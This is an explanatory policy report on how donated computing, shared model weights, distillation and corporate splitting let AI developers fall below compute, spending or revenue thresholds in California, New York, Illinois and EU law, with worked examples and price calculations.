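# How in-kind provision gets around AI rules triggered by spending, revenue or computing power

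## Thresholds and the four ways to receive resources without crossing them

In-kind provision means supplying a resource itself instead of the money to buy it. For an AI developer, the resource may be time on another firm's computers, a copy of a finished model, the text a model produces, or the work of another firm's engineers. Such arrangements are common, and most have nothing to do with the law. They matter to regulators because several governments now supervise AI developers only above a threshold, which may be based on arithmetic operations, spending or revenue. A developer that receives a resource without buying or making it can record a smaller figure and stay below the threshold while building much the same model.

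*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by a working group that Governor Gavin Newsom convened, defines a threshold as a rule that compares some quantity with a fixed value and applies more regulatory scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. Thresholds are far older than AI. American businesses with less than $500,000 in annual gross revenue can be exempt from the record-keeping duties of the Fair Labor Standards Act, and banks with $250 billion or more in assets face closer supervision by the Federal Reserve.

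### Why lawmakers use them

Nobody can measure the harm a model might do before the model exists, but lawmakers can measure things that tend to go with that harm, such as computing power. A developer can estimate how much computing power a training run will need when it draws up the budget, while safety test results come only after development and effects on the public only after release. If a firm knows early that a law covers it, it has time to prepare, and the law can apply to the training itself.

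An outsider may also be able to check a count. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* warns, based on experience in New York, that a rule may fail when each firm decides whether the rule covers it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives outside checking as one reason to count computing, because the companies that operate the machines can confirm how much a customer used without disclosing the customer's secrets. So far this is mostly a possibility. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), no existing regime has an independent technical way to confirm the figures developers report, or to detect whether a developer avoided a threshold by reusing other models or dividing a training run across reporting boundaries.

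Thresholds also spare small firms. California's 2025 law on "frontier" models, meaning the most advanced general-purpose ones, includes a finding in favour of "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025). Legislators raised the law's revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million in response to objections before the bill passed, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). On November 30, 2026, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a proposed threshold of 10^25 operations, arguing that rich laboratories could absorb compliance costs more easily than their smaller rivals, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*.

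The exemption has a drawback, since small firms can build powerful models too. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, noted that the models the Chinese company DeepSeek then offered fell below California's computing threshold, although US government testers had found them far easier to hijack than comparable American models. The California legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future, and that new legislation may then be necessary.

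### What the laws count, and what follows

Three quantities are in common use: training compute, spending and revenue.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. It is easily confused with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares training compute to the distance a car travels and chip performance to the car's speed. In an example from Heim and Koessler, one Nvidia A100, a common AI chip, runs at 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. A training run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law, would occupy about 530,000 such chips for a week or 10,000 for a year. The European Union's threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25. Sacks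 put today's leading models at about 10^27. These thresholds apply only to training. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), no existing compute threshold attaches a duty to inference, the running of a finished model to answer requests.

Spending thresholds take several forms. A California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024 would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a pending Michigan bill that combines $5 million of computing for a model with $100 million of computing across the developer's models in the previous twelve months. Revenue thresholds count a company's income from all sources. California's is $500 million a year, and Maldonado reports in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that New York and Illinois have adopted the same one.

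Compute thresholds apply to a model and revenue thresholds to a company, while spending thresholds can apply to either.

Developers that cross a threshold take on extra duties. In California, a developer over only the computing threshold must publish a short report on each new model and notify the state of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. A developer that is also over the revenue threshold must also write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. Illinois goes further and requires outside evaluation, as CSIS notes. The European Union requires developers above its threshold to test their models, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models against theft.

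### How developers make a model

A model consists largely of its weights, which are numbers, often many billions of them, set during training. Anyone who has the file of weights can copy it for almost nothing, and the copy contains the result of all the computing used to train the model.

Most of that computing traditionally goes into pre-training, in which the developer runs a vast and varied body of text through the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model predicts the text better. Fine-tuning continues this process on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as worked mathematics or good answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

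How much of this computing a law should count is disputed. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, because in 2024 fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much computing as pre-training, and because downstream developers repeatedly fine-tune the same model. California instead counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer.

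Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student needs less computing than it would to learn the same things from raw text, because the outputs already reflect what the teacher can do. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, give the example of Orca, a model with 13 billion weights that learned from OpenAI's ChatGPT and GPT-4 and used about a tenth of ChatGPT's training compute.

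### Four routes

A cloud company can give a developer computing time, often as cloud credits, which let the developer use the provider's machines up to a stated value for free, at a discount or in return for shares. This lowers the developer's spending but does not change its training compute, because the chips perform the same operations whoever pays.

A developer can also start from model weights that another firm has shared under a private agreement or published openly. This reduces the computing operations the developer performs and the money it spends, but does not change its revenue.

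Distillation likewise reduces the computing operations a developer uses, and therefore its spending, but doesn't affect its revenue. The teacher model is already trained, usually at another company's expense, and the student's developer may have only a collection of text.

The last way is to divide a group's work among several companies, which lowers each company's revenue and spending but doesn't change the number of computing operations used for any one model. Laws address this with aggregation rules, which add up the figures of affiliates before comparing the total with the threshold. Companies are affiliates if one controls the other or the same party controls both. California's rule adds up only revenue.

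| Route | Training compute | Spending | Revenue | Rule that would count it anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Given compute | Unchanged | Falls | Unchanged | Market-price valuation: count computing at what it would cost to buy |
| Shared weights | Falls for the recipient | Falls | Unchanged | Count the original training run |
| Distillation | Falls | Falls | Unchanged | Count some of the teacher's computing |
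| Split companies | Unchanged for each model | Falls for each company | Falls for each company | Aggregation rule |

These routes are easy to combine. Suppose that a laboratory with $2 billion in revenue buys a minority stake in a start-up, gives it $50 million of computing time and lets it train on the outputs of the laboratory's best model. The start-up has paid nothing for computing, and its student model may need fewer than 10^26 operations to train. If the stake does not give the laboratory control, the two companies are not affiliates, and the laboratory's revenue is not added to the start-up's. The start-up could then stay below all three kinds of threshold, even though most of its model's ability came from a training run far above them.

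### Ordinary business, avoidance and evasion

Nothing in that example implies a wish to escape regulation. A start-up takes credits because it is short of cash, and the provider hopes it will become a paying customer. Engineers build on published weights because repeating someone else's pre-training would be wasteful, and they distil large models because small ones are cheaper to run. Companies set up subsidiaries for tax, for liability and to bring in investors. Such activity is common. Pistillo and Villalobos report that by the end of 2024 the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than a million models, including over 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama. Hardly any of their makers could have been near a threshold.

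Avoidance is narrower and means lawfully arranging one's affairs to stay outside a rule. For example, a developer might stop a run at 9 × 10^25 operations because the threshold is 10^26. Evasion means breaking the rule, for instance by performing 2 × 10^26 operations and reporting half. The same contract for free computing could be ordinary business for one developer and avoidance for another, and an outsider who sees only the contract will struggle to tell which.

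Pistillo and Villalobos tried to avoid the problem of motive by looking at effects. They imagine a developer whose model is below the threshold and who "fine-tunes" it with a large amount of general-purpose data to avoid a new training run that would cross the threshold. They propose counting fine-tuning only when it is large enough to create new general abilities, and they derive a minimum size from published measurements of how a model's error falls as training compute grows. In those measurements, error is roughly proportional to compute to the power −0.15, and random variation between runs is around 1%, so an improvement of about 2% is the smallest that one can be confident is real. Achieving it takes 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144 times the original compute, or 14.4% more, which they round up to 15%.

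A 15% rule is a sensible way to separate a minor update from a disguised retraining, but it relies on an average. The paper acknowledges exceptions, including a method that greatly improved a model's results on some tasks with 0.1% to 1% of the original computing power. A developer using that method would stay well under the limit.

### How much could move

Looking at effects instead of intentions means asking how much AI development can move below a threshold with no real change in what developers build. Heim and Koessler expected little to move, at least for thresholds that count operations. They argued that a developer that cuts its training compute to get below the threshold will generally end up with a weaker model, which poses less risk and so no longer warrants the regulation. Their argument assumes that the architecture and training method stay the same. Distillation and shared weights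 break that condition, because the developer then starts from the product of someone else's computing.

How far the argument fails depends on the size of the saving. Pistillo and Villalobos cite one set of experiments in which the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less computing, and they treat a tenfold saving as the upper end of the range. A model that would need 10^27 operations from scratch, about the level of today's leaders, would need 4 × 10^26 with a 60% saving, still well above California's line. A tenfold saving would bring it to exactly 10^26, which is just low enough because the law applies only above that number. For a model that would need 2 × 10^26, a 60% saving is enough. On these figures, distillation most easily brings models under the line when they would otherwise be a little over it, while the leading models would need savings near the top of the range.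 Those savings are uncertain because, as Pistillo and Villalobos caution, the estimates come from experiments that weren't designed to measure them.

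## Legal texts that count computing power

A law that counts computing operations needs a rule for whose operations go into the total. One firm may pre-train a model, another may fine-tune it, and the training data may come from a third party's model. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union all count operations, but they have different rules for which ones to include.

### The clause three states share

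California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on a broad data set) trained with more than 10^26 operations. In the text on the legal research site Counsel Stack, the total includes the computing power used for the original training run and for any later material changes that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model".

Counting the operations used to train a model is harder when more than one company does the work. Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and gives the weights to a start-up, which adds 2 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning. The finished model took 1.1 × 10^26 operations to train, but neither company performed more than 9 × 10^25.

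On a broad reading, the start-up has made a frontier model. The clause doesn't specify who must have done the original run, and a "preceding" model need not be the developer's own. This reading also fits the purpose of counting computing power, because what a model can do depends on all the computing used to produce its weights, whoever paid for it. On a narrow reading, only the start-up's own 2 × 10^25 operations count. "The developer" is the only party the clause mentions, and a legislature that wanted to count one company's computing toward another's total would normally say so.

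The broad reading is probably the better one for deciding whether the model is a frontier model, but that alone does not give the start-up any duties. SB 53 places duties on a "frontier developer", which it defines as a person who has trained or started to train a frontier model and who for that model "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the 10^26 specification. The start-up used 2 × 10^25. One could argue that a company building on existing weights also uses the computing power behind them, but that stretches the ordinary meaning of "use" and would make anyone who slightly adjusts a very large open model a frontier developer. The legislature set out to spare small companies, so it is very unlikely to have meant that. The laboratory also stayed under the threshold, so this frontier model probably has no frontier developer.

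The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, copies both definitions almost word for word. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, and they take effect on January 1, 2027. The law firm concludes that companies that only use, license, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers, but this does not settle the start-up's case.

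Illinois also copied the compute clause but changed the definition of the developer. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which began as SB 315, defines a frontier developer as a person who trains a frontier model, or initiates its training, "using computing power that meets the technical specifications". This definition drops the words about what the person has used. The start-up's defence is therefore weaker in Illinois, because reinforcement learning is training and, if the original run counts, the computing power meets the specifications. The same company could be a frontier developer in Illinois but not in California.

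Illinois came close to dealing with this directly. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed on May 19, contained two sentences about modified models that are not in the enacted law. Under them, if an unaffiliated person made a modified or derivative version of a model, the company that trained the original would not be the frontier developer of that version, but the person would be if they met the definition for it. The sentences would not have solved the start-up's problem, because they use the same definition and do not state whether the original training run counts toward the modifier's total.

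The three state laws also don't make clear whether to count the computing a developer uses when one model writes training material for another, because none of them lists it. Each clause sets out what the total "shall include", which is a minimum, so a regulator could argue that data generation is part of training. The developer would reply that legislators listed training runs and later modifications but not data generation.

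In New York and Illinois, a "person" can be a group of persons acting in concert, so two companies that plan a training run together might count as one person, with their operations added into one total. California's list of definitions has no such entry. In all three states, giving a frontier model to another company mainly for development or evaluation is not "deployment". The public report on a new model is due at deployment, so a laboratory can privately give a partner the weights for further development without owing a report for the transfer.

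New York can clear this up most easily, because its Department of Financial Services can make rules under the Act. California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the definitions, by January 1, 2027 and every year after that (Morrison Foerster, *California enacts AI safety transparency regulation TFAIA SB 53*, 2025).

### What the European Union counts

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above its 10^25 threshold has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. Unlike the American clauses, the Act addresses the generation of synthetic data, which is training data produced by a model. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs that open an EU law, counts the computing used for this toward the threshold, along with pre-training and fine-tuning.

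The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) give the details. The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it has been able to fine developers since August 2, 2026.

The Commission generally expects developers to count all computing that contributes to a model's capabilities. If a developer trains on synthetic data that the public cannot access, it counts the computing used to generate all of that data, including samples it discarded. For example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 counts the computing for all 100. Developers need not count the computing used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because that data may be impossible to distinguish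 from other material online.

A developer that merges existing models or starts training from existing weights adds the computing power used to produce those weights to its total. This explicitly states the broad reading of the California clause.

In distillation, the developer counts the operations spent running the teacher to produce private data but need not count those spent training the teacher. The Commission also leaves out safety testing, failed experiments whose results the developer discards, and the training of auxiliary models such as reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. It explains the exemption for public data but not the one for teachers. One possible practical reason is that the student's developer often doesn't know how much computing the teacher took. Another is that counting the training of a single large teacher would push all its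 students over the threshold, however small they were.

The exemption applies even when the teacher and the student belong to the same company. A laboratory could therefore train a teacher with far more than 10^25 operations, keep it in-house, and sell only a student that falls below that threshold. Another part of the guidelines may close this gap, because the Commission treats a model as placed on the market if a company uses it in internal processes essential to a product or service for others. A teacher that generates the training data for a commercial student might qualify, and the laboratory would then owe the full duties for the teacher. The guidelines do not address this case.

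Developers must estimate the total before pre-training starts and notify the Commission within two weeks if they expect to exceed the threshold. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips, the time they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they actually reach:

C = N × L × H × U

For many large language models, the developer can instead multiply the number of weights by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, then by six. Either way, the estimate must be accurate to within 30%.

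The threshold is also only a presumption, which a developer can try to rebut by showing that its model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The state laws' definitions contain no such power, so in California a distilled model that stays under 10^26 operations is not a frontier model, however capable it is.

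### The one-third test

A company that modifies another company's model takes on the duties of a provider, the Act's word for the responsible developer, only if the change is significant. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third as much computing power as training the original model. A company that exceeds this threshold has to document only the modification. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the modified one does too, and the company takes on the heavier duties for such models.

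The Commission made the test relative because the same amount of extra training data takes more computing power on a larger model, so a fixed figure would have treated small and large models unequally. This sets a very high bar for the largest models. For a leading model trained with 10^27 operations, a third is 3.3 × 10^26, so an outside company could use three times California's threshold on further training without becoming the model's provider in Europe. Pistillo and Villalobos's proposed limit of 15% would lower the limit to 1.5 × 10^26.

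The Commission expected few modifications to meet the one-third test at first and called it "primarily forward-looking". The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the bar is high and most fine-tuning will fall below it. But in Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), lawyers report that some institutions have quickly and materially changed what open models can do by fine-tuning them with modest data and far less than a third of the original computing power. The fraction is only indicative, so the Commission can still rely on the underlying standard of a significant change in generality, capabilities or systemic risk, but a company planning its budget will look at the fraction.

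The test also leaves a gap just below the 10^25 threshold. Suppose an original model took 9 × 10^24 operations, just too few to trigger the systemic-risk duties. An independent company can add up to 3 × 10^24, bringing the total to 1.2 × 10^25, without becoming a provider, so nobody has to notify the Commission. If the original developer adds the same amount itself, or has a contractor do it on its behalf, the work counts towards the same model and the developer must notify the Commission. This narrow gap covers only original models between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 operations, because smaller ones would need more than an extra third to cross the threshold.

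Whether the modifier knows the original model's computing total matters even more. If a company cannot find out or estimate that total, the Commission replaces the relative test with a fixed threshold, which for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24. For a 10^27 model, that is a hundredth of the threshold for a company that knows the total. Laboratories rarely disclose the total, and a partner that receives it along with the weights can use much more computing before reaching the threshold.

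### New York's lost clause on distilled models

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the version of RAISE that lawmakers first passed, included distillation in its definition of a frontier model. The definition covered any model that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing. It also covered any model that a developer made by "applying knowledge distillation" to such a model, if the computing for the distilled model cost more than $5 million.

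That second definition seems aimed at distillation, but it would have caught very few companies besides the big laboratories. The duties fell only on a "large developer", which had to have spent more than $100 million in total on computing for frontier models. A start-up that spent $6 million distilling another company's best model would have produced a frontier model but had no duties under the bill. The bill's first print, also from the New York State Senate, put the $5 million figure in the definition of a large developer instead, but it had the $100 million condition as well. The clause would mainly have stopped a big laboratory from treating its own small distilled models as exempt.

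The definition of distillation also had gaps. It covered "supervised learning", in which the student learns from example answers, so it might have missed a student that learns by reinforcement from a teacher's scores. The student had to be smaller than the teacher and have similar or equivalent capabilities, which left room to dispute how similar they had to be. The teacher had to be a frontier model of the first kind, so the definition would have excluded a model distilled from a distilled model.

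Hochul signed the bill on December 19, 2025, having already agreed changes with the legislature. A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety And Education Act* (2025) noted at the time that California's law did not explicitly cover distilled models. The March 2026 amendment then repealed the whole article, including the distillation clause, and replaced it with California's definitions. The governor's memorandum had objected to the bill in general, saying it would burden large-scale models "without adequate specificity". Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the result as closer alignment with California that may ease compliance across states. The clause seems to have been dropped for the sake of that alignment, since neither account suggests that anyone argued against it on its merits.

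### Two proposals for how to count

Outside the statutes, researchers and companies have proposed accounting rules that differ most over work surrounding the final training run. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, argue that a developer should count all its technical spending on a project, including spending on data preparation, training versions that it later abandons, and training a teacher model for distillation. They cite DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported direct costs of less than $6 million. They argue that this figure was misleadingly low because it left out the cost of a stronger DeepSeek model that had served as a teacher.

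They would also count what a developer buys, including queries to another company's model, and what it gets through partnerships. Legal entities that formally collaborate on a model would be treated as one developer, so a laboratory and a start-up working under a joint contract would add their operations together, even if neither controlled the other.

Free, openly available resources are exempt. Casper and his co-authors justify this on the grounds that the computing behind open models and data sets is often impossible to trace, and that anyone can use them, so they set a baseline any developer can reach without effort. To stop a company from publishing a half-finished model, downloading it again and restarting the count from zero, they propose to keep counting anything the same developer released recently, for example in the six months before the new project began. Six months is a fairly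 short wait for a company that plans its releases, though it would have to give its base model to every competitor in the meantime.

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, favours a narrower count. Casper and colleagues summarise its 2024 advice as counting only end-to-end training, leaving out recomputed operations and discarded branches, and adapting the calculation to the context. They object that this would let developers move large parts of a project outside the count. Like the Forum, they accept reasonable estimates, and they would require an itemised report that an auditor could check. They also recommend separate thresholds for cost and computing, because a developer can trade one for the other. For example, generating training data by machine takes many operations but costs less than paying people to write it, which takes none.

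The Commission's position lies between the two. It counts the computing power used to generate private data that is later discarded, as Casper and his co-authors would. It does not count the computing power used to train the teacher model, even when the teacher is the developer's own, whereas they would count it in that case.

### One student model under every text

Suppose a start-up trains a student model from scratch with 8 × 10^24 operations, using data generated by an unaffiliated company's model. Training that teacher model took 2 × 10^26 operations, and generating the data took another 4 × 10^24.

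| Law | Operations counted | Threshold | Result for the start-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York as amended, Illinois | 8 × 10^24, or 1.2 × 10^25 with data generation | 10^26 | No duties |
| European Union, if the data is private | 1.2 × 10^25 | 10^25 | Presumed systemic risk |
| European Union, if the data is public | 8 × 10^24 | 10^25 | Below the systemic-risk threshold |
| New York as first passed | None for the student; its cost and its teacher's status decide | $5 million for the student | Frontier model, but no duties |

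In the three states, the dispute over whose operations count does not change the result in this case. The student has new weights, so it is not a modification of a "preceding" model, and even the highest count comes to 1.2 × 10^25. Only a rule that counted the teacher's training would cover the start-up, because it would raise the total to 2.12 × 10^26.

In Europe, the outcome depends on whether the start-up must count the computing power used to generate the data. Under the Commission's test, that depends on whether the public can get at the data, regardless of who ran the teacher. If the teacher's owner generated the data and gave it to the start-up privately, the start-up would still have to count the 4 × 10^24. If the owner published the data set, the start-up would not have to count it, and the same model would fall below the systemic-risk threshold. This is the clearest case in any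 of the four laws of an in-kind gift changing a developer's legal position, although the owner would have to make the gift to everyone.

The start-up may also struggle to count correctly, because the teacher ran on someone else's machines and the start-up saw only the text that came back. A 30% margin is large when the total is this close to the threshold. If the true figure is 1.2 × 10^25, an honest estimate of 9.3 × 10^24 is within the margin but below the threshold.

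The original New York clause was based on cost. One of the Commission's worked examples is a model that took 370,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips, or about 6.5 × 10^23 operations. At that rate, the student's final run would take roughly 4.5 million chip-hours and cost more than $5 million at any price above about $1.10 an hour. The teacher would have cost over $100 million at the same price, so the student would have been a frontier model. The start-up would not have been a large developer, because it had spent nowhere near $100 million.

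Under the rules Casper and colleagues propose, the start-up would count 1.2 × 10^25 if it bought the teacher's outputs, and 2.12 × 10^26 if the two companies had formally collaborated on the student. The Forum's approach, as Casper and colleagues describe it, would probably give 8 × 10^24.

Suppose instead that the teacher's owner shares the weights and the start-up uses its 8 × 10^24 operations to fine-tune them. On the broad reading of the state clauses, the result is a frontier model of 2.08 × 10^26 operations. In California and New York the start-up can answer that it used only 8 × 10^24 itself, while in Illinois it might well be a frontier developer. In Europe the start-up is not a provider, because the fine-tuning amounts to 4% of the original computing, below the threshold of a third. But if it cannot find out or estimate the original's computing, a fixed limit of 3.3 × 10^24 applies.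 The fine-tuning exceeds that limit, so the start-up becomes the provider of a model with systemic risk.

### How many models the thresholds reach

A threshold low enough to catch the student above would also catch many other models. In *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study by outside experts for the Commission's research service, Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues (2025) concluded that a threshold of 10^25 would catch too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They thought compute thresholds worked best for identifying the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and recommended 10^26, with a review twice a year.

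By their figures, the computing power used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, or tenfold in about a year and a half. The leading models are now at around 10^27, so if that pace continued, the leading models of the time reached 10^26 roughly a year and a half ago and 10^25 about three years ago. Every developer that has since reached those levels is also above a fixed threshold set there. Erben and colleagues suggested tying the threshold to the largest known training run, for instance at a tenth of it, which today would also give about 10^26.

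Raising the European threshold to 10^26 would make the regulator's list much more manageable. It would also remove the start-up in the example, whose total is only 1.2 × 10^25, from the one law that reaches it. The study acknowledges that any definition of cumulative computing gives developers a reason to build models in ways that satisfy it on paper. One of its suggestions for checking reported figures would be particularly useful for distillation. Regulators would investigate models that perform unusually well for the computing their developers declare. A good student model would stand out because its developer has counted little or none of the computing that went into its teacher.

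## Legal texts that count money

A threshold in dollars can measure either what a developer paid for computing or what the computing was worth. These amounts differ when somebody supplies the computing at a discount or for free. A start-up that trains a model on $150 million worth of free computing is below a $100 million threshold based on payment but above one based on value. Other laws base their thresholds on the developer's revenue, regardless of its costs.

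### Computing valued at market prices

SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, included a test based on the market value of computing. Under the text archived in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), training a "covered model" had to take more than 10^26 operations, and that computing had to cost more than $100 million at "average market prices" for cloud computing when training began. The developer had to make a reasonable estimate of this cost. The official analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047*, gives almost the same formula.

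The clause puts a price on the computing and does not mention who paid for it. Free computing therefore counts in full, as does computing on chips the developer owns rather than rents.

SB 1047 also covered companies that fine-tuned another developer's covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations and computing that cost more than $10 million "if calculated" at the average market price. A company that received the weights and the computing as gifts would still have been covered if it did that much fine-tuning.

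According to the legal blog Inside Global Tech, the dollar threshold was meant to exclude models developed by small companies. Valuing computing at market prices serves that purpose poorly, because a small company doesn't become larger when a backer gives it computing. It makes more sense if the aim is to measure the size of the model. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the threshold for the number of operations, but not the dollar threshold, which would have risen only with inflation.

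New York's RAISE Act, as lawmakers first passed it, mixed a payment test with a market-price test. The New York State Senate's text defined compute cost as "the cost incurred to pay for compute" used in the final training run, which sounds like a payment test, but the same sentence required the developer to calculate that cost from "average published market prices" in the United States. The Act's $100 million conditions for a frontier model and for a "large developer" both used this definition, but a large developer also had to have "spent" the money.

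Readers interpreted the test differently. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *RTFB the RAISE Act*, took compute cost to mean the published market price and praised the definition as clear and generous. Lawyers at A&O Shearman described the Act as tying coverage to "aggregate compute spend".

The value reading is probably better for deciding whether a model is a frontier model. If only actual payments counted, market prices would have been unnecessary, because a developer could have added up its invoices. A developer using free computing could reply that the law used market prices to cover companies that train on their own chips, which those companies did pay for. Its argument is stronger on the definition of a large developer, because "spent" is an odd word for using a gift. On that view, a laboratory could have trained a frontier model on donated computing without owing any duties. No court is likely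 to decide the point, because the 2026 amendment removed the cost test, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms.

The first version also counted only the cost of the final training run, so a laboratory could spend $300 million on experiments and abandoned runs and stay below the threshold if its final run cost $90 million. It also covered gifts of whole models. If a developer transferred all intellectual property rights in a frontier model and kept none, the recipient became the large developer, but a licence did not have that effect.

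The amended definitions in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* have no such transfer rule. A frontier developer is now someone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model, so a company that acquires a finished model outright probably does not qualify.

### From operations to dollars

A value test needs a price, and the calculation is short:

cost = operations ÷ (peak speed × share of peak used × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

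An Nvidia H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second. If a training run uses 40% of that speed, each chip performs 1.44 × 10^18 operations an hour. A run of 10^26 operations therefore takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $140 million at $2 per chip-hour.

Prices this autumn were mostly above $2 an hour, although the sources disagree widely. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports a mid-October price of $2.74 on an index of actual transactions and a median of $3.53 across 36 advertised rates. IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026) found offers in July from $1.38 to $12.29 an hour for the same chip. The lowest prices came from marketplaces and small providers, and the highest from the largest cloud companies, which charge customers without a contract the most.

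| Price per H100-hour | What the price describes | Value of 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| $1.38 | Cheapest offer, July 2026 | $96 million |
| $2.74 | Transaction index, October 2026 | $190 million |
| $3.53 | Median advertised rate, October 2026 | $245 million |
| $12.29 | Dearest offer, July 2026 | $853 million |

The same training run is worth less than $100 million at the lowest hourly price and more than $800 million at the highest. Its value also depends on the share of peak speed the chips reach. At 30% instead of 40%, the run takes 93 million chip-hours and is worth $254 million on the transaction index, so inefficient software makes a laboratory look bigger.

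At typical prices, though, SB 1047's dollar condition would have made little difference. A run of 10^26 operations is worth more than $100 million whenever an H100 costs more than $1.44 an hour, so nearly every model that met the compute condition would also have met the dollar condition. Fine-tuning with 3 × 10^25 operations is worth about $57 million at $2.74 an hour, far above the $10 million condition. When a law values computing at market prices, its dollar threshold is in effect a second compute threshold whose level depends on an uncertain price. SB 3444, a bill in the Illinois General Assembly, covers a model that exceeds either 10^26 operations or $100 million in compute cost. At $2.74 an hour, a model would reach the dollar threshold first, at about 5.3 × 10^25 operations.

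A reader who commented on Mowshowitz's post pointed out that a run of 10^26 operations costing $99 million would escape the original RAISE Act, and that cheaper hardware would make this easier. Hourly prices have since risen, according to Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*. The median posted price for the newest generation of chips rose from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, while the median for the generation that includes the H100 rose from $1.35 to $1.60. Neither median is the price of a single product, because the newest group includes consumer graphics cards as well as data-centre chips, and the older one includes chips weaker than the H100.

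Nvidia's newer B200 also performs about 2.25 times as many operations a second as the H100, so a run of 10^26 operations would take about 31 million chip-hours at the same 40%. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the B200's implied rental price at $9.52 an hour in late November, which would make the run worth about $290 million. At Sarı's median of $5.45, it would be worth about $170 million, and a developer could defend either figure.

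A law could reduce this uncertainty by naming an index. According to its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, SemiAnalysis publishes an hourly price for the H100, A100 and B200. The index combines a weighted average of prices at large clouds, smaller providers and marketplaces with surveys of what customers pay under contract. SB 1047 left the choice to the developer. The original RAISE Act used the word "published", which pointed to advertised rates. In October, those rates were 29% higher than the transaction index.

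### The FRONTIER Act and "amounts paid or incurred"

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) counts payments. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues as H.R. 9925 on July 23, 2026. The House referred it to two committees the same day, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no further action by early September. The bill lapses unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in January 2027.

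The bill would bar states from imposing new duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, which names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets. Federal tests could therefore displace the states' revenue thresholds.

The bill covers any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, and adds duties in two higher tiers. Both tiers count the revenue and "AI-related development expenditures" of the developer and its affiliates together over the previous 36 months, and the developer must meet both conditions.

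| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | Development spending over 36 months | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Published safety framework, annual audit, registration |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside verifier |

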